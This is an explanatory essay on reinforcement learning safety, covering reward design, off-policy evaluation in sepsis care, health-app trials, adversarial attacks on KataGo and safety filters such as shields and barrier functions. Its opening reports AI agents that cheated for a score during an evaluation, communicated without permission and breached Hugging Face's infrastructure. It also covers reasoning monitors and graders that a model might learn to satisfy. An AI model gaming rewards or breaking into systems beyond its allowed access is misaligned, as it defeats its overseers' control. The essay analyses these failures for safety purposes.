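OpenAI found a possible link to RL. During one of the training runs behind the main model involved, complex forms of cheating became more common, and the training then rewarded them. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the test. The message board also had precursors in training, where agents had sometimes found ways to communicate without permission.

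But the attack happened during an evaluation, so the agents were not exploring in order to learn. They may have brought habits from training into the test, but nobody has shown that they would have behaved well if OpenAI had rewarded them differently. METR can't settle this, because its investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

The agents in the test were also working without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its products. In a later evaluation, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The attack is good evidence that a capable model can go to great lengths for a score, but not of how often a released product would do so.

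### Ways to depend less on the reward

Supporters of RL can reply that designers don't have to write a perfect reward. They could learn one for driving from people's choices between recorded trips, using the approach OpenAI used for language. People would certainly choose a parked car over a crashed one, which would correct the worst error Knox and colleagues found. But a person watching two uneventful trips can't tell whether the driver would crash once in a million kilometres or once in ten million. Knox and colleagues also warn that developers have no obvious way to check a learned reward when they don't already know the right one, and they call blind trust in it unacceptable where safety is at stake. Their own tests would help, since engineers can also compare the scores a learned reward gives to a crash and a parked car.

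A better reply is to take the most important decisions out of the reward. If a rule forbids any route with more than a 0.1% chance of a collision, the delivery robot has to take the long route, no matter how many points a quick delivery earns. Constrained RL builds limits like this into training, and a safety filter can apply them afterwards. The rule still depends on someone knowing that the short route's risk is 1%. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to keep the solutions off its computer, which is more reliable than telling it not to look.

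Developers can also use an independent critic, as Waymo does to look for bad driving. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A critic is most useful if training doesn't reward the policy for satisfying it. Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders should catch many of the shortcuts that ordinary tests miss, and they reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. But because they are part of the reward, a model could learn to satisfy them without becoming more trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that training against misbehaviour may change only what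 a model expects its grader to reward. Developers should therefore keep some critics out of training.

These replies make a good case for using RL with an imperfect reward when something else can catch dangerous mistakes. They do not justify relying on the reward alone where people could get hurt, because no driving reward described here captures everything that matters on a road.

### Evidence that would settle the question

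A company that uses a written reward for driving could start by publishing the crash rate above which leaving the car parked would earn a higher reward than driving it. This is simple to calculate and would show whether the company had made the error that Knox and colleagues found. A stricter test would be to train several policies with different collision penalties and judge them by a measure not used in training, such as an independent team's count of near misses. If near misses fell as the reward rose, the reward would be working as intended, but if both rose together, the policy would be exploiting it.

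For language models, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on tasks with known loopholes and the other on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. They could then give both copies new tasks with planted shortcuts, as Roth and colleagues did. If the first copy cheated more, the difference would be due to what RL had rewarded. Repeating the experiment with ordinary safety training included would show how much of the cheating remains in the models customers use.

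Investigators could answer the question about Hugging Face only with access to OpenAI's training records. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the misbehaviour came from particular RL runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. If OpenAI has kept versions of the model from different stages of training, investigators could give each the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated system to find out when the cheating began.

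## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o before release but didn't catch that it made the model flatter users, and withdrew it within days. In fields like medicine and driving, a bad policy can kill someone before it is withdrawn, so developers need tests that hurt nobody. They can either run the policy in a simulator or use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how the policy would have done from records of decisions made by people or older systems. Both methods can give a bad policy a good score, and training makes this more likely because it searches for whatever scores well.

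### How a simulator misleads

Part of the simulation gap comes from physics that the simulator leaves out. Training a robot on a wide range of frictions won't prepare it for a joint that stiffens in the cold if the simulator doesn't model temperature. A simulator may also leave out the delays and hidden information that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also describes failing motors and drivers who behave in ways that didn't occur in the policy's training.

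Replayed traffic can't react to the policy, so it can hide dangerous driving. Suppose a policy cuts sharply into a gap. On a real road, the driver behind might brake hard and cause a pile-up. In the replay, that driver continues at the recorded speed, and if the gap was just long enough, the simulator counts the move as a clean merge. Simulated drivers that react are better, but the failures of the self-taught cars described earlier suggest that this is true only if they react as people do.

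Even a simulator that is right on average can mislead, because training doesn't pick policies at random. For any policy,

simulated score = true score + simulator error

and training looks for the highest total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful driving policy would score 80 both in the simulator and on the road. Another policy brakes by scraping the kerb, which works far better in the simulator than on stone, so it scores 95 in the simulator and 40 on the road. Training chooses the kerb-scraper. A longer search gives it more chances to find errors like this one.

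Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found an extreme case of a model overrating a policy. They had built the model of patients from hospital records. It assigned 100 points for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 5% for every four hours of the stay. At the real death rate of 21%, the doctors' treatment was worth about 30 points, and saving every patient would have been worth about 50. The model rated its own best policy at about 70. To reach that score, the policy would have to save everyone and end their stays in about half the usual time. A score that high is plainly implausible, but the model's makers could easily miss an overestimate of 5 points.

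### Scoring a new policy with old records

Real-world records contain no simulator errors, but they show the results of choices made under a different policy. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to the records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

Take the record of one patient's stay, with a first state s₁, an action a₁, a second state s₂ and so on for T decisions, ending in an outcome R. The probability of that exact record under a policy π is

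P(record) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and each p is the probability that the patient's condition starts or changes as it did. The p terms are the same whoever chooses the treatment. Dividing the record's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one cancels them and leaves a weight:

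w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

The value of the new policy is the sum of P_new × R over all possible records, and P_new equals P_old × w. An average of w × R over n records from the old policy therefore estimates what the new policy would achieve:

V(new) ≈ (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

With enough records, this gives the right answer without a model of how patients respond. YouTube's correction, which counted some recommendations five times, uses the same ratio for a single decision.

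The ratios multiply over many decisions, and the method becomes unreliable. Suppose the old policy made 20 two-way choices by tossing a coin, and the new policy has one fixed choice at each step. A record counts only if all 20 tosses match the new policy's choices, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576 and every other record gets zero. With a million records, there is about a 39% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then zero however good the new policy is. If exactly one record matches, the estimate depends entirely on that patient's outcome.

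The problem can also go undetected. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat calculates the variance of these weights in a simulated programme of home visits to families. It rises from 2.8 over four decisions to 256 over 16 and 5.8 billion over 64. Rawat then estimated the same variances from 100,000 simulated records, as an engineer without the exact formula would have to. The estimate for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, although the true variance for 64 is almost 80,000 times that for 32. The estimate was far too low because the sample contained none of the rare records with enormous weights.

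Statisticians have several partial remedies. They can divide by the total of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes but introduces some bias. They can also replace the weights with a value function learned from the records. Over 64 decisions in the home-visit example, plain importance sampling had a typical relative error of 285%, compared with 2.6% for the learned model. But that model had the right form for these simulated families. When Rawat gave it the wrong form, in a test with 16 decisions, its average error rose from 0.001 to 0.38. A *doubly robust* estimator combines a learned model with weights, and in principle is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. It can still vary widely from sample to sample.

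### Random data that missed the best policy

Rawat also tested whether such estimators could choose between policies in a simulated shop. The shop offers 40 customers in turn a discount of between 0 and 25%. Customers compare each offer with the shop's earlier discounts, so a generous discount can win a sale now but make later discounts less tempting. Rawat used three estimators to rank six policies from records alone: full price for everyone, a fixed 5% discount, a fixed 10% discount, random discounts, a rule that maximised immediate profit, and a policy trained by offline RL. Because the shop was simulated, Rawat could also work out the true ranking, in which full price came first.

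Each estimator used three kinds of log, all the same size. The first came from discounts chosen at random, and the second from the short-sighted rule with some random exploration. The third mixed records from seven past policies, six with fixed discounts and one using the short-sighted rule. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, averaged over 10 random seeds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

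| Estimator | Random discounts | Short-sighted rule | Seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value function | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |

The learned value function went from useless to fairly good when only the log changed. With random discounts, the policy chosen with it fell short of the best one by an average of 0.21 points, compared with about 0.20 for picking one of the six policies at random. With the mixed log, the shortfall was 0.04.

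The random log's failure is surprising because randomised data are the usual cure for bias. Random discounts average about 12.5%, so customers in that log had nearly always seen moderate discounts. If a shop charged full price, its customers would soon expect almost no discount. This policy spent 75% of its time in conditions more extreme than 99% of those in the random log. Although the log contained every discount many times, it had almost no data on how customers behave once they stop expecting one.

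The mixed log made the task easier because it included data from policies similar to four of the six candidates, and the result comes from only one invented market. Still, it gives companies a good reason to keep records of every policy they have used, along with the probability of each choice, since a new policy that resembles an old one is much easier to judge.

### The AI Clinician

Medicine needs off-policy evaluation more than most fields, because hospitals keep detailed records but can't experiment freely on patients. The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which a severe infection causes organs to fail. Doctors support circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but are often unsure how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used offline RL to look for better doses in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns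 optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

The AI Clinician is a policy trained on intensive-care records from one American teaching hospital. Its developers divided each stay into four-hour periods and used an algorithm to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. In each state the policy could choose from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died. The developers then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions in 128 other hospitals. They used a weighted form of importance sampling to estimate its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The death rate was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended.

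Gottesman's team, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, had already found serious weaknesses in both kinds of evidence. They trained a similar policy on the same hospital's records and checked how many patients their estimates depended on. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

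Such a small group is also unlikely to be typical. One version of the test gave its highest score to a policy of never giving either treatment. The only patients whose care matches that policy are those doctors considered well enough to need neither, and most of them survive.

The low death rate among patients who received the recommended doses can mislead in a similar way. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the difference between the real dose and the recommended one, and found the fewest deaths where the two matched. But they got a similar curve for a policy that treated nobody and for one that chose doses at random. This happens because sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often. Most of the doses a policy can recommend are small by comparison, so a large difference usually means the patient was very sick, whatever the policy recommends.

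Some of the learned policies would also have been dangerous, because they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records make aggressive treatment look bad and contain almost no evidence about the alternative. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that off-policy evaluation might not catch this, because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very highly. The paper deliberately omits statistical off-policy evaluation.

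In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, noting that a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most runs of the test. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy's high score came from the healthiest patients. They said the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also barred it from recommending treatments that doctors rarely used. In 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. They agreed that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

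This reply shows that the AI Clinician hadn't simply learned to treat nobody, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. If 5% of patients receive the recommended treatment in one period and, independently, 5% receive it in the next, only 1 in 400 receives it in both. The team also reported that when they simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own policy, their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with a real rate of 22.5%. The match is impressive, but it tests the model only on the treatment doctors actually gave, and the AI Clinician could save lives only by recommending something different.

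More data would not solve every problem. Doctors don't record the probability of each choice, so researchers have to estimate it. Doctors may also act on things no database contains, such as how a patient looks. If those things also affect survival, a comparison of treatments can be wrong however many patients it includes, and no statistical test can confirm that the records are complete. The policy also depends on how engineers summarise a patient. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point, the new policies matched the first on 26% of treatments.

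Gottesman and colleagues recommended that researchers consider only treatments doctors had often used, report how many patients an estimate really depends on, and ask clinicians to check every stage, including the choice of reward. They also suggested policies that offer a doctor several options with different levels of confidence. More patient records would then match the policy, and the doctor would still make the decision. The AI Clinician's creators also helped write guidelines for RL in health care, published in January 2019. A policy developed under Gottesman's advice would mostly identify which existing practices work best. That is a modest aim, but a small improvement in sepsis care could save many lives.

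The more recent *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin, a second drug for patients already receiving norepinephrine. It used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's review for JournalFeed, the learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. Patients whose care matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so it could still be right. But because it would nearly triple the use of vasopressin, it needs a randomised trial before hospitals adopt it.

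### What happened in trials with people

Imperial College London has been preparing the AI Clinician for such a trial in stages. In the first study, off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations on batches of patient data. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second, in which the system will run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. The second study is to have 64 participants, and the registry listed it as not yet enrolling in February 2026. According to MedPath, another trial registry, doctors will record whether each dose seems right and whether they would step in if a machine gave it automatically.

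These answers should reveal absurd doses, but they can't show that the policy saves lives. The AI Clinician is supposed to improve on doctors, so a disagreement could be its mistake or theirs. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%. It would also have to test doctors and software together. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how advice changed critical care physicians' choices on test cases, including choices of treatments that the advice had not mentioned.

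Mobile-health researchers have gone further, because a badly timed message does little harm. The first HeartSteps trial sent inactive adults suggestions to move. At each of five moments a day, software decided at random, with a 60% probability, whether to send one. The software didn't use RL, but the trial's records were nearly ideal for off-policy evaluation because the probabilities were known and the outcome, steps taken in the next half hour, could be measured quickly. An analysis of 37 participants, which Rawat describes, estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps each time compared with sending none. The 95% confidence interval just included zero, so even with nearly ideal records, there were too few participants to establish whether those suggestions increased steps.

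Later HeartSteps work used online RL, which keeps learning during the trial. So did DIAMANTE, which sent messages to encourage physical activity, and Oralytics, which prompted people to brush their teeth. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, PEARL, with 13,463 Fitbit users. One group received no messages. The other three received one message a day, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a questionnaire, or by an RL algorithm that engineers retrained every week.

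After one month of the PEARL trial, the RL group walked 218 more steps a day than the group that received random messages. At two months, when the main comparison was made, the RL group still walked 210 more steps a day than people who received no messages, but its leads over the random and fixed-rule groups were no longer statistically significant. Without the random group, the trial would have looked like a clear success for RL, even though much of the benefit may have come from sending any message at all. The main analysis also left out 43% of the people who enrolled, which could distort the comparison if people were left out for different reasons in different groups.

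*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* found no overall benefit from RL in a trial of text messages for depression and anxiety. People with mild depression seemed to benefit, but the researchers looked for this effect only after the trial, so it needs testing in another one. These results show that developers can run online RL with thousands of people when mistakes do little harm, but they are much weaker evidence that the learning itself improves health.

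### The Go program that lost to a trick

A trial measures average performance, so a policy can score very well and still have a weakness that ordinary testing never reveals. Xu and colleagues describe a method that Gleave and colleagues developed to search for such weaknesses, in which researchers freeze a policy and then use RL to train an opponent against it.

In 2022 a team that included Gleave built an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent played ordinary Go badly, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Its best-known trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to prevent their capture. Humans could learn to win with the same trick, and it also worked against other top Go programs.

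KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of that attack.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, so its developers had far more test data than any hospital or car company could expect to collect. The attacks on it are strong evidence that a superb record against normal opponents doesn't limit how badly a policy can fail. They are weak evidence of how often such failures happen by accident, because pedestrians don't deliberately search for ways to make a car misjudge them. Where people do have a reason to attack, as in fraud or air combat, developers should assume that somebody will search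 for such failures.

### Three ways to narrow the gap

Supporters of deployment can reply that developers can follow simulator tests with *shadow running*, in which the policy proposes actions but doesn't carry them out, before full release. This is a good test of the data as well as the policy. For example, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the AI Clinician had used some laboratory results earlier than doctors would have had them. Running it in shadow on live data would expose that problem at once.

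But shadow running, like old driving logs, can't show what the policy's own actions would lead to, and it doesn't test whether the policy can recover from its own mistakes. Developers can count disagreements and investigate the worst ones, but to score them they need a simulator or the same off-policy methods that worked poorly for sepsis.

A *staged release* gives the policy real control, first over a few cases and then over more. If the developers assign cases at random, they can measure the policy's effects, including those on later situations, which shadow running misses. A small stage will catch common failures quickly but will probably miss rare ones. It also exposes people to the policy before there is good evidence that it is safe, so each stage needs a limit on harm and a rule for stopping.

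*Richer simulators* can look for the rare cases without that risk. Instead of training a policy to do well on average, engineers can train it for the worst conditions in a chosen set:

maximise, over policies π, the lowest J(π, U) for any U in the set

Here U is one possible version of the world, such as particular frictions and sensor errors, and J(π, U) is the total reward that policy π can expect in it. Excellent results on dry roads can no longer make up for a disaster on ice. The policy may become too cautious if the set of versions includes conditions that never occur, and it gets no protection from conditions left out of the set. Engineers can also train hostile drivers against a finished policy, as the Go researchers trained opponents. Each crash they find is a fault to fix or a sign that the simulator is wrong. If they find none, the policy may be safe, or the search may have been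 too weak.

None of these methods shows how far a developer can trust its own tests, but the developer can check this by keeping a record. Before each stage of a release, it could write down the rate of collisions, overrides or bad doses that it predicts from its tests, and later publish that prediction beside the real rate. If its predictions held up over ten releases, it would have a good argument for trusting the eleventh, provided the policy had not changed too much in between. A developer would also know roughly how large a margin to add if its predictions were repeatedly too low.

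## Whether constraints and backstops can make a learned policy safe

A developer with a record like that knows how far to trust its tests, but its next policy can still make a mistake that no test revealed. Model-free RL doesn't itself guarantee against this, so engineers also limit what a policy can do. The weakest limits only change the training objective, while the strongest ones check every action before it reaches the machine.

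### Limits on average harm

*Constrained RL* tackles the constrained problem described earlier, in which designers keep harm out of the reward and count it as a cost, for example 1 for each collision. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form, which for a single limit is:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs of the policy, and d is the limit.

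The delivery robot with two routes shows what this changes. Leaving collisions out of the reward, its short route earns 8 points but has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and its long route earns 5 points and is completely safe. When the designers put collisions into the reward, they had to work out that the penalty must exceed 300 points. With constrained RL they can state the limit directly, say one collision per thousand deliveries, and let training find the penalty. The usual way to do this is the *Lagrangian method*, which trains the policy on a combined score:

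score = total reward − λ × (total cost − d)

λ is the penalty for each unit of cost, and the training program keeps adjusting it. The term λ × d is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With λ at 200, the short route is worth 8 − (0.01 × 200) = 6 points. The robot takes it and collides ten times as often as the limit allows, so the program raises λ. With λ at 400, the short route is worth only 4 points. The robot takes the long route and never collides, so the program lowers λ again.

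The penalty can keep swinging around 300 in this way, and the policy swings with it between reckless and overcautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that DeepMind's researchers had trouble with the Lagrangian method when they adapted MuZero to compress video. No single penalty suited every video and target size, and MuZero combined with the method was hard to tune and performed poorly. The researchers instead scored the policy against its own recent results, first on staying within the target size and then on picture quality.

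A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If the robot may hit someone once per thousand deliveries, the highest-scoring policy takes the short route on one delivery in ten and the long route on the rest. This uses up the whole allowance and raises the average reward from the 5 points earned by always taking the long route to 5.3. The risk on each short-route delivery is still 1%.

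An average can also hide how bad the worst case is. Suppose a cooling plant may exceed its temperature limit for an average of one minute a day. It could exceed the limit for one minute every day, or stay within it for 999 days and then exceed it for almost 17 hours on the next. Gu and colleagues also describe a version that limits the probability of going over the allowance. But if that probability can be as high as 0.1%, a plant that overheats for 17 hours on one day in a thousand still passes. A limit of zero would rule out both patterns, though Gu and colleagues warn that limits this strict can ruin performance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes constrained RL as often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because it enforces safety only on average.

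Many constrained methods also meet the limit only at the end of training, which is too late for a robot that learns on real hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is meant to stay within the limit from the first attempt. It samples many possible versions of the machine's behaviour, all consistent with the data so far, and looks for a policy that stays within the limit in every version. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the policy can attempt more. The paper reports safe learning in simulation and on real robots.

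Their proof guarantees only an average, and its conditions are demanding. The engineers need a bound on the error of their starting model and at least one policy they already know is safe. The proof can also require a very large number of versions. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but a robot that uses fewer does not have the full guarantee.

### Shields built from a model and a rule

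A *shield* sits between the policy and the machine and blocks any action that could lead to a breach of a stated rule. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain how engineers build one from a model of the surroundings and a rule written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. The rule might be "never collide" or "reach the target within 30 minutes".

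In one example, a drone carries a parcel across a grid of squares, some of which contain buildings. The drone chooses a direction, but the wind can push it diagonally. The engineers first mark every square with a building as unsafe. They then mark any other square from which, whichever way the drone flies, the wind could push it into a marked square. They repeat this step until no more squares qualify. From every unmarked square, the drone has at least one move that will keep it out of the marked squares whatever the wind does, and the shield allows only such moves.

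Working backwards like this catches danger early. In the example, a drone can be in danger three moves before it would hit anything, and a check only one move ahead would miss it.

The shield's guarantee is absolute within the model, because the calculation always assumes the worst possible wind. In a simulated test, Könighofer and colleagues made a second drone try to collide with the first. The shielded policy never broke the rule, even during training, and learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded policy took. The unshielded policy also learned to avoid collisions eventually, but it had to learn from collisions during training.

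A shield that assumes the worst can be too strict. Sensors occasionally fail, and a shield that assumed they always fail would keep the drone on the ground. A *probabilistic shield* instead allows an action if the drone could still keep the chance of a breach below a threshold for some number of steps. In another simulated test, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each move, and the thresholds were 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. With the 0% threshold, the drone flew around the buildings. With the other two, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. Those two policies also learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded policy or the one with the 0% threshold.

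A policy behind a probabilistic shield can run a total risk far above the shield's threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster over four steps, and each step offers a safe action and a risky one with a 10% chance of disaster. Taking the risky action once uses up the whole allowance. A shield that counts only future risk will still permit it at every step, because the policy could always act safely from then on. If the policy takes the risky action all four times, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but accept it, because the stricter alternatives are hard to compute or can leave the policy with no permitted action.

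### When nobody has a model

*RECREG* closes that loophole by giving each step its own share of the total risk. It trains one policy to do the task and another only to avoid breaking the rule. The shield allows a task action if the safety policy could take over immediately afterwards and keep the chance of a breach within that step's share. In the four-step example, equal shares would be 2.5% each, so the shield would always block the risky action, even though using it once would be within the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore prefer a running balance that subtracts only the risk the policy has actually taken.

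RECREG's developers tested it on small simulated worlds, including a simplified Pacman. With an exact model of the game, it kept the Pacman rule 99.7% of the time, against a target of 99%. In a media-streaming task it managed 95.1% against a target of 96%, a shortfall the developers attribute to sampling error. They also used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, to test a version that learns its own model. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the two comparison methods and rarely broke the rules.

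Learning the model brings back the problem of dangerous exploration. One of RECREG's guarantees for unknown worlds applies only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times during training. A delivery company would have to do that in a simulator, so the simulator's accuracy would limit the shield's reliability.

The number of states is another obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues say that the best current shields can handle models with billions of states but that real uses may need far more. Because speed and position vary continuously, engineers usually protect moving machines such as cars with equations instead of a list of states.

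### Filters for moving machines

A *control barrier function* is a formula, b, for how much safety margin a machine has left. It is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge. The safety filter receives the machine's present state and the policy's proposed action, and uses equations of motion to predict the next state. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the action passes only if

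b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α × b(current state)

If α is 0.2, for example, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, so the machine can approach the edge but never cross it. When an action fails the check, the filter replaces it with the closest action that passes.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 35 metres from a stopped lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so its margin is 10 metres. The filter lets the margin shrink by at most a fifth every tenth of a second, so after the first step it must be at least 8 metres. If the policy holds the car's speed, the car covers 2 metres and the margin is exactly 8, so the filter allows the action. If the policy's action would speed the car up by 2 metres per second every second, the margin would fall to about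 7.5, so the filter blocks it and makes the car hold its speed. At the next step the margin may shrink by only 1.6 metres, so the car has to start braking.

This formula is useful because it includes the stopping distance. A filter that checked only whether the car was touching the lorry would allow the car to be one metre away at full speed. Schoellig and colleagues note more generally that a machine can satisfy every limit now and still have no way to avoid breaking one later.

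Finding a good barrier function for a complicated machine is hard. A *predictive safety filter* plans an escape instead. Each time the policy proposes an action, the filter searches for further actions that would bring the machine to a state known to be safe, such as parked at the roadside, without breaking a limit on the way. If it finds them, it lets the action through unchanged. If not, it changes the action as little as it can until an escape exists. Since the previous step had an escape plan, the filter can always fall back on the rest of that plan, provided its model of the machine is right. But the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step, which may be difficult for a fast machine with complicated physics.

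A filter can even help a policy learn. Schoellig and colleagues trained a policy to swing a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They required the cart to stay between −1 and 2.4 on its track, and a barrier filter checked every push during training, including the random ones the policy made to explore. The cart stayed within the limits, and the policy reached high scores in fewer attempts than one trained without a filter. One likely reason is that the filter kept the policy from wasting attempts on forbidden parts of the track.

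The cart is an easy case, with well-understood physics and one simple limit. A policy that has always trained behind a filter has had less need to learn to avoid the limit by itself, so engineers should keep the filter in the released product rather than remove it to save computing time.

### How BCOOLER leaves room for error

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for BCOOLER, which controlled two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. No one had a reliable set of equations for either plant, so the filter uses learned predictions and adds a margin for possible errors in them.

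Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads the plant's sensors and generates up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings. All of them satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves, such as the lowest water temperature a chiller may aim for. BCOOLER can enforce these with certainty, because it chooses the settings. Another 24 limits apply to what the sensors will read later, which it can only predict. Ten neural networks, trained on the same records from different random starting points, each predict the energy use and those readings over the next 15 minutes. For each reading with an upper limit, a combination passes only if

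average prediction + multiplier × uncertainty ≤ limit

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions, so it is large when they differ widely. Suppose the limit is 12.5, the average prediction is 12.0, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. The average plus twice the uncertainty is 13.0, so BCOOLER rejects the action even though the average prediction is within the limit. From the combinations that pass, it usually picks one with low predicted energy use, and 5% of the time it tries a promising one with a less certain prediction.

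The real trials used a multiplier of 1, and the action in the example would have barely passed. If the networks' disagreement matched their true errors, and those errors followed a bell curve, an action that barely passed would break the limit about 16% of the time with a multiplier of 1 and about 2% with a multiplier of 2. A higher multiplier is safer but leaves fewer actions to choose from.

Disagreement among the networks doesn't reveal every error, however, because ten networks trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way. Something close to this happened during development. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks could predict its records well without using the settings at all. Such networks would all predict that a dangerous action was as harmless as a normal one. The engineers found the fault by testing the networks against a few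 dozen relationships they knew to be true, such as that running too many chillers on a quiet day wastes energy. They then gave the networks fewer, better-chosen inputs and trained them on BCOOLER's own, more varied data.

If no combination passes, or if a reading exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, the existing rule-based controller takes over again. Staff can also switch BCOOLER off whenever they are uneasy about it. Once it is switched off, a person has to turn it back on.

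The engineers needed this fallback because the limits sometimes contradicted one another, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. In other cases the limits blocked actions that the old controller took routinely. The engineers and managers fixed these problems one by one during the trials.

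They also used hand-written rules, not the learned model, to decide how many chillers to run. A chiller should not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a bad choice could last far beyond the model's 15-minute forecast. The model chose only settings that it could soon change again.

The energy savings of 9% and 13% come from live tests of about three months at each site, in which BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily. At the site for which Luo and colleagues plot the results, BCOOLER kept within the limits about as often as the old controller did. Both sometimes violated them, partly because some of the limits were too tight. This is good evidence that a filter and a fallback can make RL usable in a building. The trials were too short to test each safeguard separately, so they don't show how much the margin for uncertainty contributed.

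### Approving a policy before release

Filters work on one action at a time, but a plant operator also has to decide whether to install a new policy at all. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical procedure with three possible outcomes: deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and keep the conventional controller.

The operator first writes a specification, called a contract, that sets out the mix of conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the tests) and the controller to fall back on. A program then tests the policy in a simulator, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, and a neural network uses the results to estimate how often the policy would fail. The procedure adds a margin to this estimate, based on how badly the network had underestimated the risk of other policies. With a 5% limit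 and a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, a policy with an estimated failure rate of 2% would go into use, one at 4% would lead to an abstention, and one at 7% would fail.

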